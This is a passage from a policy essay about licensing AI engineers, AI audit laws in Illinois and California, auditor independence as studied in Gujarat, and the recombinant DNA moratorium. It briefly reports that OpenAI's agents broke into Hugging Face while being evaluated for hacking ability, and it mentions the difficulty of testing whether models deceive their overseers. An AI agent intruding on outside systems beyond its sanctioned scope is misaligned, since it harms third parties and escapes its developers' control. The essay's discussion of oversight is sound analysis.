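A 1999 bill in the Texas Legislature would have stopped the board from issuing software licences until it had carried out an advisory committee's recommendations. The bill died in committee, but in May 2002 the board's website still listed only 44 licensed engineers who specialised in software. Two Rice University professors, who had been sceptical from the outset, had not been asked about licensing by a single student in four years. They concluded in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that the scheme had had "practically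 no effect, either positive or negative".

Laplante, who supported licensing, forecast in *Safe and secure software systems* that at least ten states would require licences for certain software engineers by 2013, and that all states would probably do so within a few years. A national exam began in 2013. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) had developed it with the Texas board and two parts of the IEEE, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018).

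NCEES, the national council that runs engineering exams, reported in 2018 that the software exam had drawn 81 candidates in five sittings. Only 19 people registered for April 2018. NCEES reviews any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. It reviewed the software exam under this rule and decided to drop it after the April 2019 sitting. The low turnout suggests that hardly anyone needed the licence to get work, but it is little evidence of whether licensed engineers write safer software.

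### The industrial exemption

Under the industrial exemption, many US engineers who work for manufacturers do not need a licence. Laplante explains that a state licence is meant to guarantee basic competence in engineers whom members of the public hire directly. A town hiring someone to design a bridge may be unable to tell a good engineer from a fraud, whereas a large company can usually judge its own staff. The Rice professors made this argument about software, adding that companies would continue to develop most of it, especially the software that most affects public safety.

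The argument shows that companies may not need the state's help to avoid hiring incompetent engineers, but it doesn't address how to protect the public from a company that hires excellent engineers and orders them to cut corners.

The Texas scheme had the same gap. According to *Not Now, Not Like This*, it applied only to consultants, not to software engineers employed by the companies that made safety-critical systems. A consultant who advised a medical device maker for two weeks might have needed a licence, while the staff who wrote the devices' software did not. The column concluded that the scheme would probably have little or no effect on safety.

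An AI licensing law with this exemption could cover a freelancer who sets up a chatbot for a shop but not the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The exemption also makes Texas a weak test of the expertise account. The board controlled a title and some consulting work, but companies could still hire whomever they liked, so a software engineer who refused an order was as easy to replace as before.

### Challenger and the Hyatt Regency

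Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. On the night before the shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, he and other engineers argued for a delay because they feared that rubber seals in the boosters would fail in the cold. NASA officials challenged their reasoning. Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers and recommended the launch. A seal failed, and all seven people on board died.

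Boisjoly's sense of duty led him to speak up, and his later testimony to a presidential commission helped the public learn what had happened. But he could not stop the launch, because the decision belonged to his managers. Requiring a licensed engineer to approve each launch might have helped, since whoever signed would have been risking their career. The rule could also have failed if the managers had found a licensed engineer who was more willing to sign.

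Licensed engineers in the United States approve designs with a personal seal. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) describes the 1981 collapse of a walkway in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The main civil engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to a part of the walkway that someone else was managing. He argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held instead that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of its structural elements.

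This judgment came too late to help the people on the walkway, but it meant that engineers could no longer excuse themselves by blaming a colleague, which is easy to do in any large team. That gives them good reason to check a colleague's work before they seal it.

### Sharma's proposal for AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants AI engineers to be responsible in the same way. Whoever gives final approval to a decision about an AI product would answer for all the work behind it, from choosing the data to red-teaming.

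Under Sharma's proposal, Congress would first set up a federal licensing board. States license most professions in the United States, but she prefers a national board because AI crosses borders so easily, and the federal government already licenses pilots and operators of nuclear reactors. In her earlier essay, *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), the board consisted of AI engineers. In the 2025 article, she adds members of the public and suggests equal numbers of practising AI engineers and other members.

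The board would then decide who needs a licence. Sharma would require one for building commercial AI products, but not for work in research labs or open-source communities, just as doctors who study new treatments in a laboratory are not practising medicine. She would count training a model as AI engineering and let the board decide whether compiling the training data or testing the model also counts.

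Next, the board and professional associations would write technical and ethical standards. Sharma finds the ACM code "threadbare" beside medical guidelines. Her example of a better standard is the manual American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research for it, testing draft criteria in practice and responding to public scrutiny. Sharma also wants AI degrees to cover the technology's risks, because very few require courses in safety, security or ethics.

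Finally, the profession would discipline its members. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to a tribunal, which could fine her, limit the work she may do, or revoke her licence. Anyone her work harmed could also sue her for malpractice. The court would hear from other experts about what competent AI engineers customarily do and compare her conduct with that. Sharma thinks this would protect careful engineers from juries that treat every bad outcome as proof of negligence. She expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors.

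These rules are meant to shift power from companies to engineers. Suppose the profession banned the open release of highly capable models. An engineer at Meta could then refuse to work on such a release, and Meta could not give the job to a colleague instead, since the ban would apply to the colleague too. If managers pressed either of them to break the ban, the company would risk a lawsuit. The engineer could also take her licence to another employer, or use it to reassure investors if she started her own company.

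Sharma's proposal closely follows the logic of the expertise account, and as long as it has no industrial exemption, it avoids the main flaw of the Texas scheme. It works best against an order to build something in a way that engineers already know is bad. But an engineer can refuse only what a standard forbids, and executives would still choose which products to build and when to sell them. In the 2023 essay, Sharma replies that boards and executives lack the technical expertise to judge whether their plans are feasible or wise. She adds that a hospital cannot cut its budget so far that its doctors must commit malpractice. The hospital argument is convincing where people know roughly how much care patients need, but less so for a new AI model, where engineers may disagree about how much testing is enough.

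Sharma returned to the proposal in October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked into the technology company Hugging Face. In an interview for Fordham's news site, *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* (Gosier, 2026), she described the "oath" as an ethos that puts duties to society above profits. Under her proposal, engineers could dissent from an order "without having to resign", and a self-regulating association would set standards, investigate members and protect them.

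She also said that there was no quick fix, such as a law requiring AI engineers to have licences. The engineers who build these systems first need to be able to meet freely and share what they know, because that is how professions develop. The 2025 article relied mainly on licences, while the interview puts more weight on a shared purpose, which is closer to the commitment account.

### A licence for the person who signs

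Sharma would license many of the people who build AI products, whereas *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) proposes licensing only the people who approve the products. The law would require a professional with a protected title, provisionally "AI Architect", to sign off certain AI systems.

The architect would check the data, follow best practice and accurately explain to people how a system reaches its decisions. By law, her professional duties would take precedence over her duties as an employee. Her employer could not legally dismiss her for carrying them out, and she could claim wrongful dismissal if it did. She would have to carry insurance to compensate people she harmed through negligence. A regulator could discipline her for misconduct, and in the worst cases a court could strike her off the register.

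NiFhaolain and colleagues found 229 regulated professions in Ireland, of which 69 must carry insurance against professional negligence. All 69 involve risks to people's health, safety or rights, and AI can threaten all three. The survey shows that the proposal would not be unusual, but it does not measure whether regulation made any of these professions safer.

The architect would be in a stronger position than the heads of ethics at some AI companies, since a company can ignore its own guidelines or abolish their posts. But the company would still choose and pay the architect. It could avoid a wrongful-dismissal claim by hiring someone agreeable, and an architect who hoped for promotion might learn which objections were unwelcome. The proposal would be safer if an outside body appointed the architect, or if the regulator regularly checked systems she had approved.

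NiFhaolain and colleagues would first have governments buy only AI systems that an architect has approved, then extend the requirement to other areas in stages. This is more practical than licensing the whole occupation at once, because a government can refuse to buy a product without first deciding who counts as an AI engineer.

### Can anyone set the exam?

The ACM's doubt about what to test also applies to AI. The legal scholar Bryan Choi, whom Sharma cites, is sceptical of holding AI engineers to a professional standard of care because their field is new and lacks agreed standards. Sharma thinks these are reasons to create a profession, because doing so would force the field to mature. Standards can begin with crude minimum rules against the worst practices and become more detailed later. Medicine became a profession before its knowledge was complete, and doctors still prescribe some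 drugs without knowing why they work.

Her best evidence comes from the hundreds of AI tools developers built to help with COVID-19. One review she cites examined 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course and found none fit for clinical use. Reviewers could see that developers had made basic errors in training and testing, so an exam could reasonably cover how to avoid them.

An exam on how to tell whether a model will deceive its overseers would be much harder to write, because there are no settled methods. Sharma's reply therefore works for ordinary engineering mistakes but much less well for the risks that most concern AI safety researchers, where the ACM's worry about false assurance still seems right.

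### Who would need a licence?

People with many different job titles help to build AI, and a legal definition could soon become outdated. Canada has had this problem with software. Every province and territory reserves the title "software engineer", but each regulates the work differently. NiFhaolain and colleagues report that regulators have found the work hard to regulate because it overlaps with software development.

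Sharma proposes letting the licensing board update the definition. She notes that nurse practitioners now do work that only doctors once did. In the Law Gazette, the barrister Jacob Turner and the policy specialist Tristan Goodman suggest defining the regulated person by function, as UK financial regulation does. Their rule would cover any individual who "develops AI systems in the course of business", including paid staff at non-profits. A machine-learning engineer could not avoid it by changing her job title, but it might also cover a junior programmer who had no say over whether a product was safe.

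The simplest approach is to license only the person who signs the approval form. A company may argue over whether someone who cleans data is an AI engineer, but it will know who signed the form. However, everyone else could leave safety to the signatory, which would be risky unless she had the time and authority to inspect their work.

### Outsiders and foreign competitors

Licences can protect the people who already have them. Sharma concedes that some US licensing rules make little sense, and cites a finding that cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She also accepts that doctors have used their control of licensing boards to keep others out. The Rice professors feared a similar effect in software, where companies would lose the advice of most leading researchers if only licence-holders could act as consultants.

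She proposes putting lay members on the board and enforcing competition law against it. Enforcement became easier in 2015, when the US Supreme Court held that state licensing boards could face antitrust claims. She also argues that licensing individuals is better for competition than licensing companies or models, which would push talented people towards the biggest firms. That seems right, but licensing individuals might still exclude self-taught programmers who can't afford an approved degree, even if big companies have no special privileges.

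The risk that licensing would drive work abroad is harder to deal with. In *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that licensing was feasible, and one of his readers asked how it could prevent human extinction if other countries did not require it. Sharma herself told Gosier that the United States is unlikely to slow down AI development without an international agreement, since comparably powerful models are coming out of China.

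Turner and Goodman expect licensing to attract business. They think Britain's lawyers and accountants are well regarded abroad partly because they are highly regulated, and that regulated AI developers could likewise compete on quality. That argument might persuade a hospital that wants a reliable product, but not a company that makes money by being first. A procurement rule would be more effective, because it could apply to any supplier that wanted the contract, wherever its engineers worked. But it could not stop a foreign company from building a dangerous model and selling it elsewhere.

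### Would the industry write its own rules?

Sharma wants AI engineers to help set the standards because they know the most about the technology and are more likely to follow rules they helped write. But many work for, and own shares in, the companies the rules would restrain, so they could set a standard their employers already meet.

An AI licensing board could have the same problems as state medical boards, which Sharma reports are short of staff and money. She also reports that the public often sees professional discipline as too slow, too secret and too soft. She would fund the AI board properly, open its disciplinary process to the public, and appoint lay members with a particular interest in enforcement. A separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce the standards, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission does in accounting.

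Separate enforcement would help if engineers wrote good rules but hesitated to punish their friends. If the rules themselves were weak, the agency could only enforce weak rules. Lay members could vote against a weak rule if they recognized it as weak, but they might depend on company engineers to explain it. The board would therefore need some technical experts who neither worked for AI companies nor hoped to soon.

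### What would suit safety research

Sharma's exemption for research would leave many AI safety researchers outside the licensing system. This is partly desirable, because researchers might fail a compulsory exam for doubting the methods it tested, and people without credentials could no longer contribute.

The case for licensing is stronger when a company relies on safety research to justify releasing a product. A researcher who reports that a model is safe enough to sell is doing something close to what an engineer does when sealing the design of a building. The law could require a named, licensed person to approve that claim, protect her from dismissal if she refused, and hold her responsible for checking the evidence behind it. Navaie's standards for release claims could give her a first checklist, with items such as whether anyone outside the company had repeated the main tests. The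 law could also require her to disclose what nobody had tested, since she could not guarantee that the model was safe.

Such a rule would need to cover some work that happens before release. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. Sharma's comparison with medical laboratories works for a small experiment on a harmless model, but an AI agent that can access the internet may harm outsiders while its developers are still studying it. A law could exempt most safety research from licensing and still require an independent signature before a company runs such tests.

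## Auditors and evaluators of AI systems

Checking other people's systems is closer to having formal credentials than any other work AI safety researchers do. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and the auditor must sign a report on whether the developer has followed the state's safety rules. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and the UK government is trying to make AI auditing a profession.

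British officials call this work assurance, which means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. It includes red-teaming as well as compliance audits, which check whether a company has followed required procedures, and technical audits, which test a system directly, for example for accuracy or bias.

### What people in the field agree on

In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) asked what it would take to turn assurance into a profession. They interviewed 15 people with experience of AI audits, model evaluations, technical standards, or the training and certification of auditors. Groves works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and Winecoff and Bogen work at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit.

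The people interviewed by Groves and colleagues broadly agreed that assurance should check claims about an AI system's performance and risks, and that it takes technical skill, knowledge of the law and experience of managing risk. But they described such different methods that the researchers found "no coherent set of activities" behind the name. Several people with a background in fields such as finance wanted to keep the word "audit" for work with defined standards and consequences, while others used it as shorthand with clients. A company that advertises an "audit" of its model may therefore have bought anything from a rigorous examination to a brief review.

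Few people have deep expertise in all three areas, so the interviewees preferred teams of specialists. A team checking whether an AI system allocates housing fairly, for example, might need a sociologist who understands bias in housing markets. Individual credentials are less informative for such teams, because one person's exam result is weak evidence of the whole team's skills. Groves and colleagues suggest certifying people in separate tracks. An official body can also accredit a whole firm, which suits teamwork better, though an accredited firm could still send its least experienced staff.

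The interviewees supported certification but disagreed about who should award it, and some doubted that it would make audits more effective. They were also divided on technical standards, which could make audits more consistent but could also limit what auditors examined. Fifteen interviews can't show how common these disagreements are. People who sell assurance also stand to gain if customers regard it as a profession, so their enthusiasm should be treated with caution.

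Groves and colleagues expected the profession to arise mainly from regulation and market demand. They advised the field to show clients how assurance could support their revenue as well as make them accountable, because governments were moving away from regulation in 2025. This advice is practical, but an auditor who sells her work as a way for clients to win customers will find it awkward to deliver a report that would lose them business.

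### The UK's plan for a profession

In September 2025 the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* presented assurance as a way to build confidence in AI and so encourage people to adopt it. Groves and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 UK companies already offered AI assurance goods or services, about 80 of them specialists. According to a summary by WiredGov, the government was concerned that the quality of these goods and services was unclear.

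It planned to form a consortium of professional bodies and other organisations. In its first year the consortium would produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and an account of what information auditors need from the companies they check. Certification of individual professionals would come later.

The consortium has since launched, but BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the code and the skills framework as work still to do. BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, leads the work on professionalisation, and techUK, a trade association for technology companies, heads an industry advisory group. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, by techUK, reports that investors now ask for evidence of assurance, insurers consider it when deciding on coverage, and buyers are starting to write AI governance into contracts.

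If techUK is right, these customers could help enforce a voluntary code by rejecting reports from auditors who had not signed it. But the customers mostly want to know whether a product will cost them money. A bank buying a chatbot has much more reason to check whether it gives customers wrong answers than whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

One kind of certification already exists, but it is for companies rather than auditors. The national accreditation body, UKAS, accredits organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A certificate shows that a company has suitable management procedures, but not that any particular model is safe.

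### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first US law to require large AI developers to undergo independent audits. The requirement covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

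During debate on the bill in May, the Republican leader in the state senate, John Curran, complained that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then added rules on who could be one. The final Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models (the Act's term for models above the computing threshold). It does not require auditors to pass an exam or hold a licence.

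Under the Act, a developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the result. It must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published safety documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

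The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report, which must name the audit staff and disclose their conflicts of interest.

Much of this audit is about whether a company has kept its own promises. Each developer must write a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Suppose one company promises to test every model with outside experts for a month but stops after three weeks. A second promises only "appropriate testing" and spends an afternoon on it. The first has clearly violated its framework, while the second can argue that it has followed its own, even though its model is probably more dangerous.

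Auditors have one way around this problem. The same section of the Act forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor can compare a company's public statements with its internal test results. A company that described its afternoon of tests as thorough might have broken this rule.

The industry group TechNet objected that Illinois would be asking private actors to make "highly subjective determinations". That would be a serious problem if auditors had to certify that a model was safe, since experts disagree about how to show this, but it is less serious when an auditor has to check whether the company ran the tests it promised.

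The state may learn less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain them as far as those concerns allow. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report.

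### California's register and its voluntary scheme

From January 2029, California will require anyone who sells or conducts certain AI audits to be on a public state register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the law. The law covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, so registration is a kind of licence.

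The state licenses AI auditors by registering them, without an exam. This avoids the problem of deciding what to test, which troubled the ACM. Applicants list any certifications they hold, describe their services in up to 500 words, and submit a standard procedure that explains why their methods should be considered accurate. The state publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Customers can use it to compare auditors, but must judge the methods themselves.

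The law is more detailed about independence. Auditors may not evaluate their own work. A firm may not assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, she held a job at the company with material responsibility for what the audit covers. Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that rule. An auditor can therefore seek a job with the company as soon as the audit ends, unless the state agency uses its power to add stricter rules.

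Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their profession's standards. California's accountancy board investigates accountants who break the law on AI audits. An accountant may therefore risk the licence she needs for her other work, whereas an AI researcher who loses her registration can go back to research.

The other California law, SB 813, creates a voluntary status for organisations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, and no developer has to hire one of them. The state must publish its criteria by January 2028 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, also describes the scheme as voluntary.

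Under earlier drafts of the law, if an approved body had certified a model that later injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. In the final law, an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This gives developers less reason to look for a lenient certifier, but also less reason to hire a certifier at all.

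| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Anyone selling or conducting a covered audit, from 2029 | Nobody |
| Competence | Experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety | A team that collectively has the skills for the audit | Enough technical expertise, under criteria the state has yet to set |
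| Money | No financial interest in either direction; no fee that depends on the result | No interest likely to impair independence; reasonable pay is allowed | Payment at market rates; no fee that depends on the result |
| Other ties | Disclosure of staff conflicts | Limits on past jobs, job-seeking during the audit and auditing one's own work | No operational or management dependence on the company |
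| Penalty | Up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | Suspension or loss of the status |

All three laws let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. Groves and colleagues call this second-party assurance because the auditor has a contract with the company. They reserve "third-party" for reviewers without such a contract, so the "third party" that Illinois requires is a second party by their definition.

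### What happened when plants stopped paying their auditors

An experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat gives the best evidence of how much this matters. Since 1996 the state had required certain industrial plants to submit an annual environmental audit. The plants hired and paid the auditors, who visited three times a year to measure pollution.

The system's formal safeguards were strong. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But the usual price of an audit didn't cover the cost of taking the measurements, so auditors were probably making up some of the numbers.

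Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private auditors, and randomly assigned about half to the new system for two years. The rest continued to hire their own. The new system had four parts:

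1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Auditors often put the figure just below the limit, where it was less likely to attract attention than a very low one. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, which implies that roughly 6% of audits still contained one.

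Duflo and colleagues also looked at auditors who worked under both systems at the same time. These auditors reported more honestly on the plants they had been assigned than on the plants that had hired them, so it is hard to attribute the false reports to bad character or poor training.

The result also shows a limit of the expertise account. Gujarat's certified auditors had a legal monopoly, but a plant could still replace an honest certified auditor with a more obliging one, because the regulator did little to check whether auditors reported honestly.

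Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most if auditors reported honestly. More frequent government inspections seem to have done less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report on the same project for one of its funders, describes a separate trial that raised inspections from roughly two to four a year. In a preliminary analysis, the extra inspections did not significantly reduce pollution.

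The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from removing the plants' control over payment and how much from the repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### What Gujarat suggests for AI audits

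Illinois and SB 813 ban fees that depend on the result, but a client can still replace an auditor whose report it dislikes. A plant in Gujarat could do this, so it did not need a contract promising extra money for a clean report. An AI developer can do the same. If an audit firm has three large clients and one is unhappy with a report, the firm may lose a third of its income without anyone breaking the law.

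The state could remove this threat by appointing the auditor itself and paying her from a levy on developers. Illinois will already charge large developers for the cost of running the Act, so it would have a way to collect the money. Random assignment would be harder because there are few suitable auditors. Latham & Watkins expects financial auditors to lack expertise in AI safety, and many safety researchers to lack audit experience or independence from developers. But even if only four firms qualified, the state could choose among them, and the developer could no longer dismiss one for being too strict.

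Random repeat measurements would also be a weaker check on AI auditors, who will have far fewer clients. In Gujarat, each visit to a plant had a 20% chance of being checked. If the checks were independent, an auditor who invented the readings for all three yearly visits to one plant had about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of facing at least one repeat measurement, and an auditor with many plants was almost certain to face one. With so few AI audits, though, the state could afford to have a second team repeat part of every one.

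To recheck an audit of an AI system, a second team would need a clear question. The developer would also have to keep a copy of the exact model, and the first auditors a full record of their methods. Two teams testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack may get different answers because one gave it better instructions or more time, whereas two engineers measuring smoke from the same chimney should get similar numbers. Many compliance questions are easier to recheck. For example, whether a company ran a test before releasing a model can be checked against dated records.

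Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the plants expected the regulator to act on them. If Illinois receives reports with the most important findings blacked out, improving auditors will achieve less. Letting a few security-cleared officials read the full version would help, and would not require the developer to reveal its secrets to competitors.

### Evaluators who do not work for a fee

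Some outside evaluators are non-profits, such as METR, which measures what advanced models can do and helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. An evaluator funded by donors has no fee to lose if a developer dislikes its report. But donors may have their own interests, such as shares in an AI company, so the evaluator should disclose who they are.

A non-profit evaluator may still depend on developers for access. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but only the developer can share one before release or turn off its safeguards so that outsiders can see what it can do. A developer that disliked a critical report could refuse to share its next model. The evaluator would face much the same pressure as an auditor in Gujarat, even though the developer had not paid it.

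A legal right of access would reduce this pressure, but Illinois gives that right only to the auditor the developer has hired. AB 1405 may not help either, because it governs audits of compliance with state law. It may not cover a research group that measures a model's hacking skills without assessing whether the company has followed any rule.

The right to publish matters as much as access. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a company's reassuring safety tests used an older, weaker model than the one it is about to sell. If the contract lets the company approve every publication, the public may never find out. Some details do need protection, and Navaie's levels of disclosure offer a way to protect them, as long as someone other than the company decides which level applies. AB 1405 usefully requires the auditor's report to describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did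 not assess, and any important gaps in her access. Without this rule, a company could present two days of testing as a complete examination. But the law requires the auditor to give this report only to the company.

Staff moves between developers and evaluators are harder to deal with. Evaluators need people who understand the most advanced models, many of whom work for the companies that build them. A five-year ban on auditing a former employer would keep old loyalties from influencing audits, but it would also exclude much of the knowledge an auditor needs. A waiting period before auditors can join a developer they have audited, like the one California dropped, seems easier to justify. It would let evaluators recruit from developers while reducing the temptation to write a lenient report in the hope of a job. Staff who still own shares in a developer should sell them or stay out of its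 audits.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to having embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Such an evaluator might notice problems that a visitor would miss, such as a team quietly dropping a failed test, or engineers worrying about a model described as safe in the official report. Groves and colleagues observe that internal teams usually know a system better than external ones but are less independent. Embedding is meant to combine an internal team's knowledge with an external team's independence.

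Embedding an evaluator in an AI company could weaken her independence. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In their own study, better incentives made auditors much more honest, but those auditors spent only about a day at each plant, three times a year. An embedded evaluator might work with the same engineers every day for months, and come to share their deadlines and their confidence in the product. She could more easily stay impartial if someone outside the company paid her and reassigned her regularly, and if the company had to explain publicly any decision to end her access.

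## Scientists' pledges on recombinant DNA and missile defence

Scientists have made public promises to limit their own work. In 1974 a group of leading biologists put off some experiments in genetic engineering and asked everyone else to do the same. In 1985 and 1986 thousands of physicists and engineers pledged to refuse money for research on missile defence. No law or licence required either promise, so both cases help to test the commitment account of professions, which bases professional duties on a public promise.

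### The experiments that biologists put off

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning experiments with SV40, a monkey virus that can turn human cells cancerous in the laboratory. Peterson (2010) recounts in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that other scientists urged Berg in 1971 to call off the experiments because of the risk of infection, and that he did so early the next year.

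His decision didn't stop anyone else. By 1974 other scientists were asking for plasmids, small pieces of DNA that can carry foreign genes into bacteria. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some were planning the type of experiment Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled.

Berg then chaired a committee for the US National Academy of Sciences. In its open letter, published in July 1974 as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to contain them. One type would make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, or able to produce toxins, in ways not already found in nature. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself.

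In the letter, the committee asked only for care in experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria, because its members disagreed about how dangerous these were. The committee acknowledged that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. It also asked for an international meeting and for guidelines from an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency.

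The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped develop the technique, so the restriction they asked others to accept would also affect their own research. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but that the moratorium was "universally observed". The letter provided for no inspections, so it is hard to be certain that every laboratory complied.

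Britain's Medical Research Council helped the biologists by effectively banning the experiments. The British public was already worried, because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people. In the United States, at least one company that sold the necessary enzymes also helped, by telling customers in an enclosed notice that they must not use them for the experiments named in the letter.

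### How advice became a condition of funding

The international meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975. Peterson counts 153 participants, of whom 133 were molecular biologists, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. Some feared that calling any experiment hazardous would make the pause permanent, while others feared that governments would ban the research if scientists seemed careless. Berg later said that the debate turned around when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting stricter safety rules for the riskier ones.

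*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), published that June, set out the conference's conclusions and divided experiments into four levels of risk. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and not eat at work. At the highest, they had to use airlocks, shower when leaving, and work with bacteria that could not spread outside the laboratory. The statement advised against some experiments even in the best existing laboratories. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous organisms and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

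This was still only advice for individual scientists to follow until national bodies wrote codes of practice. NIH turned the advice into a rule in June 1976 by issuing guidelines that bound all the recombinant DNA research it supported. NIH funded the vast majority of such projects, so a scientist who ignored the guidelines could lose the money she needed to continue. Other federal agencies later agreed to require compliance from the researchers they funded (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

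NIH did not have enough staff to monitor all these laboratories, so it relied heavily on committees at the universities and research centres. Committee members were therefore checking their own colleagues, although a university with large NIH grants had good reason to take the job seriously.

The Asilomar statement also gave scientists a standard to hold NIH to. In 1975 NIH's advisory committee adopted a draft that many people thought was weaker than the statement. Berg and others who had been at Asilomar criticised it, 48 biologists signed a joint protest, and the committee tightened it in December. The final guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar statement. NIH director Donald Fredrickson testified to the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment that the guidelines prohibited more experiments than the statement had and banned the release of recombinant molecules into the environment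 (*Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232*, hearing transcript, 1977).

Within a few years scientists found that the dangers were much smaller than many had feared, and NIH relaxed the rules. In 1981 it exempted research with K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that about 80% of studies used. That year David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped to organise Asilomar, proposed with Allen Campbell making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. The advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions that received NIH funding. If the rules had still depended on the signatories' promise, they might have ended when those scientists changed their minds.

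The dangers turned out to be small, but this does not show that the pause was a mistake. Nobody had good evidence about them in 1974, and the NIH issued its guidelines less than two years after the letter.

### Why private companies fell outside the rule

NIH could set conditions for its own staff and the people it funded, but it had no legal power to regulate anyone else. A drug company that paid for its own research could ignore the guidelines. Fredrickson told the House subcommittee that federal lawyers and officials had reviewed laws on workplace safety, toxic substances, hazardous transport and public health, and had concluded that none, alone or in combination, would clearly cover all recombinant DNA research.

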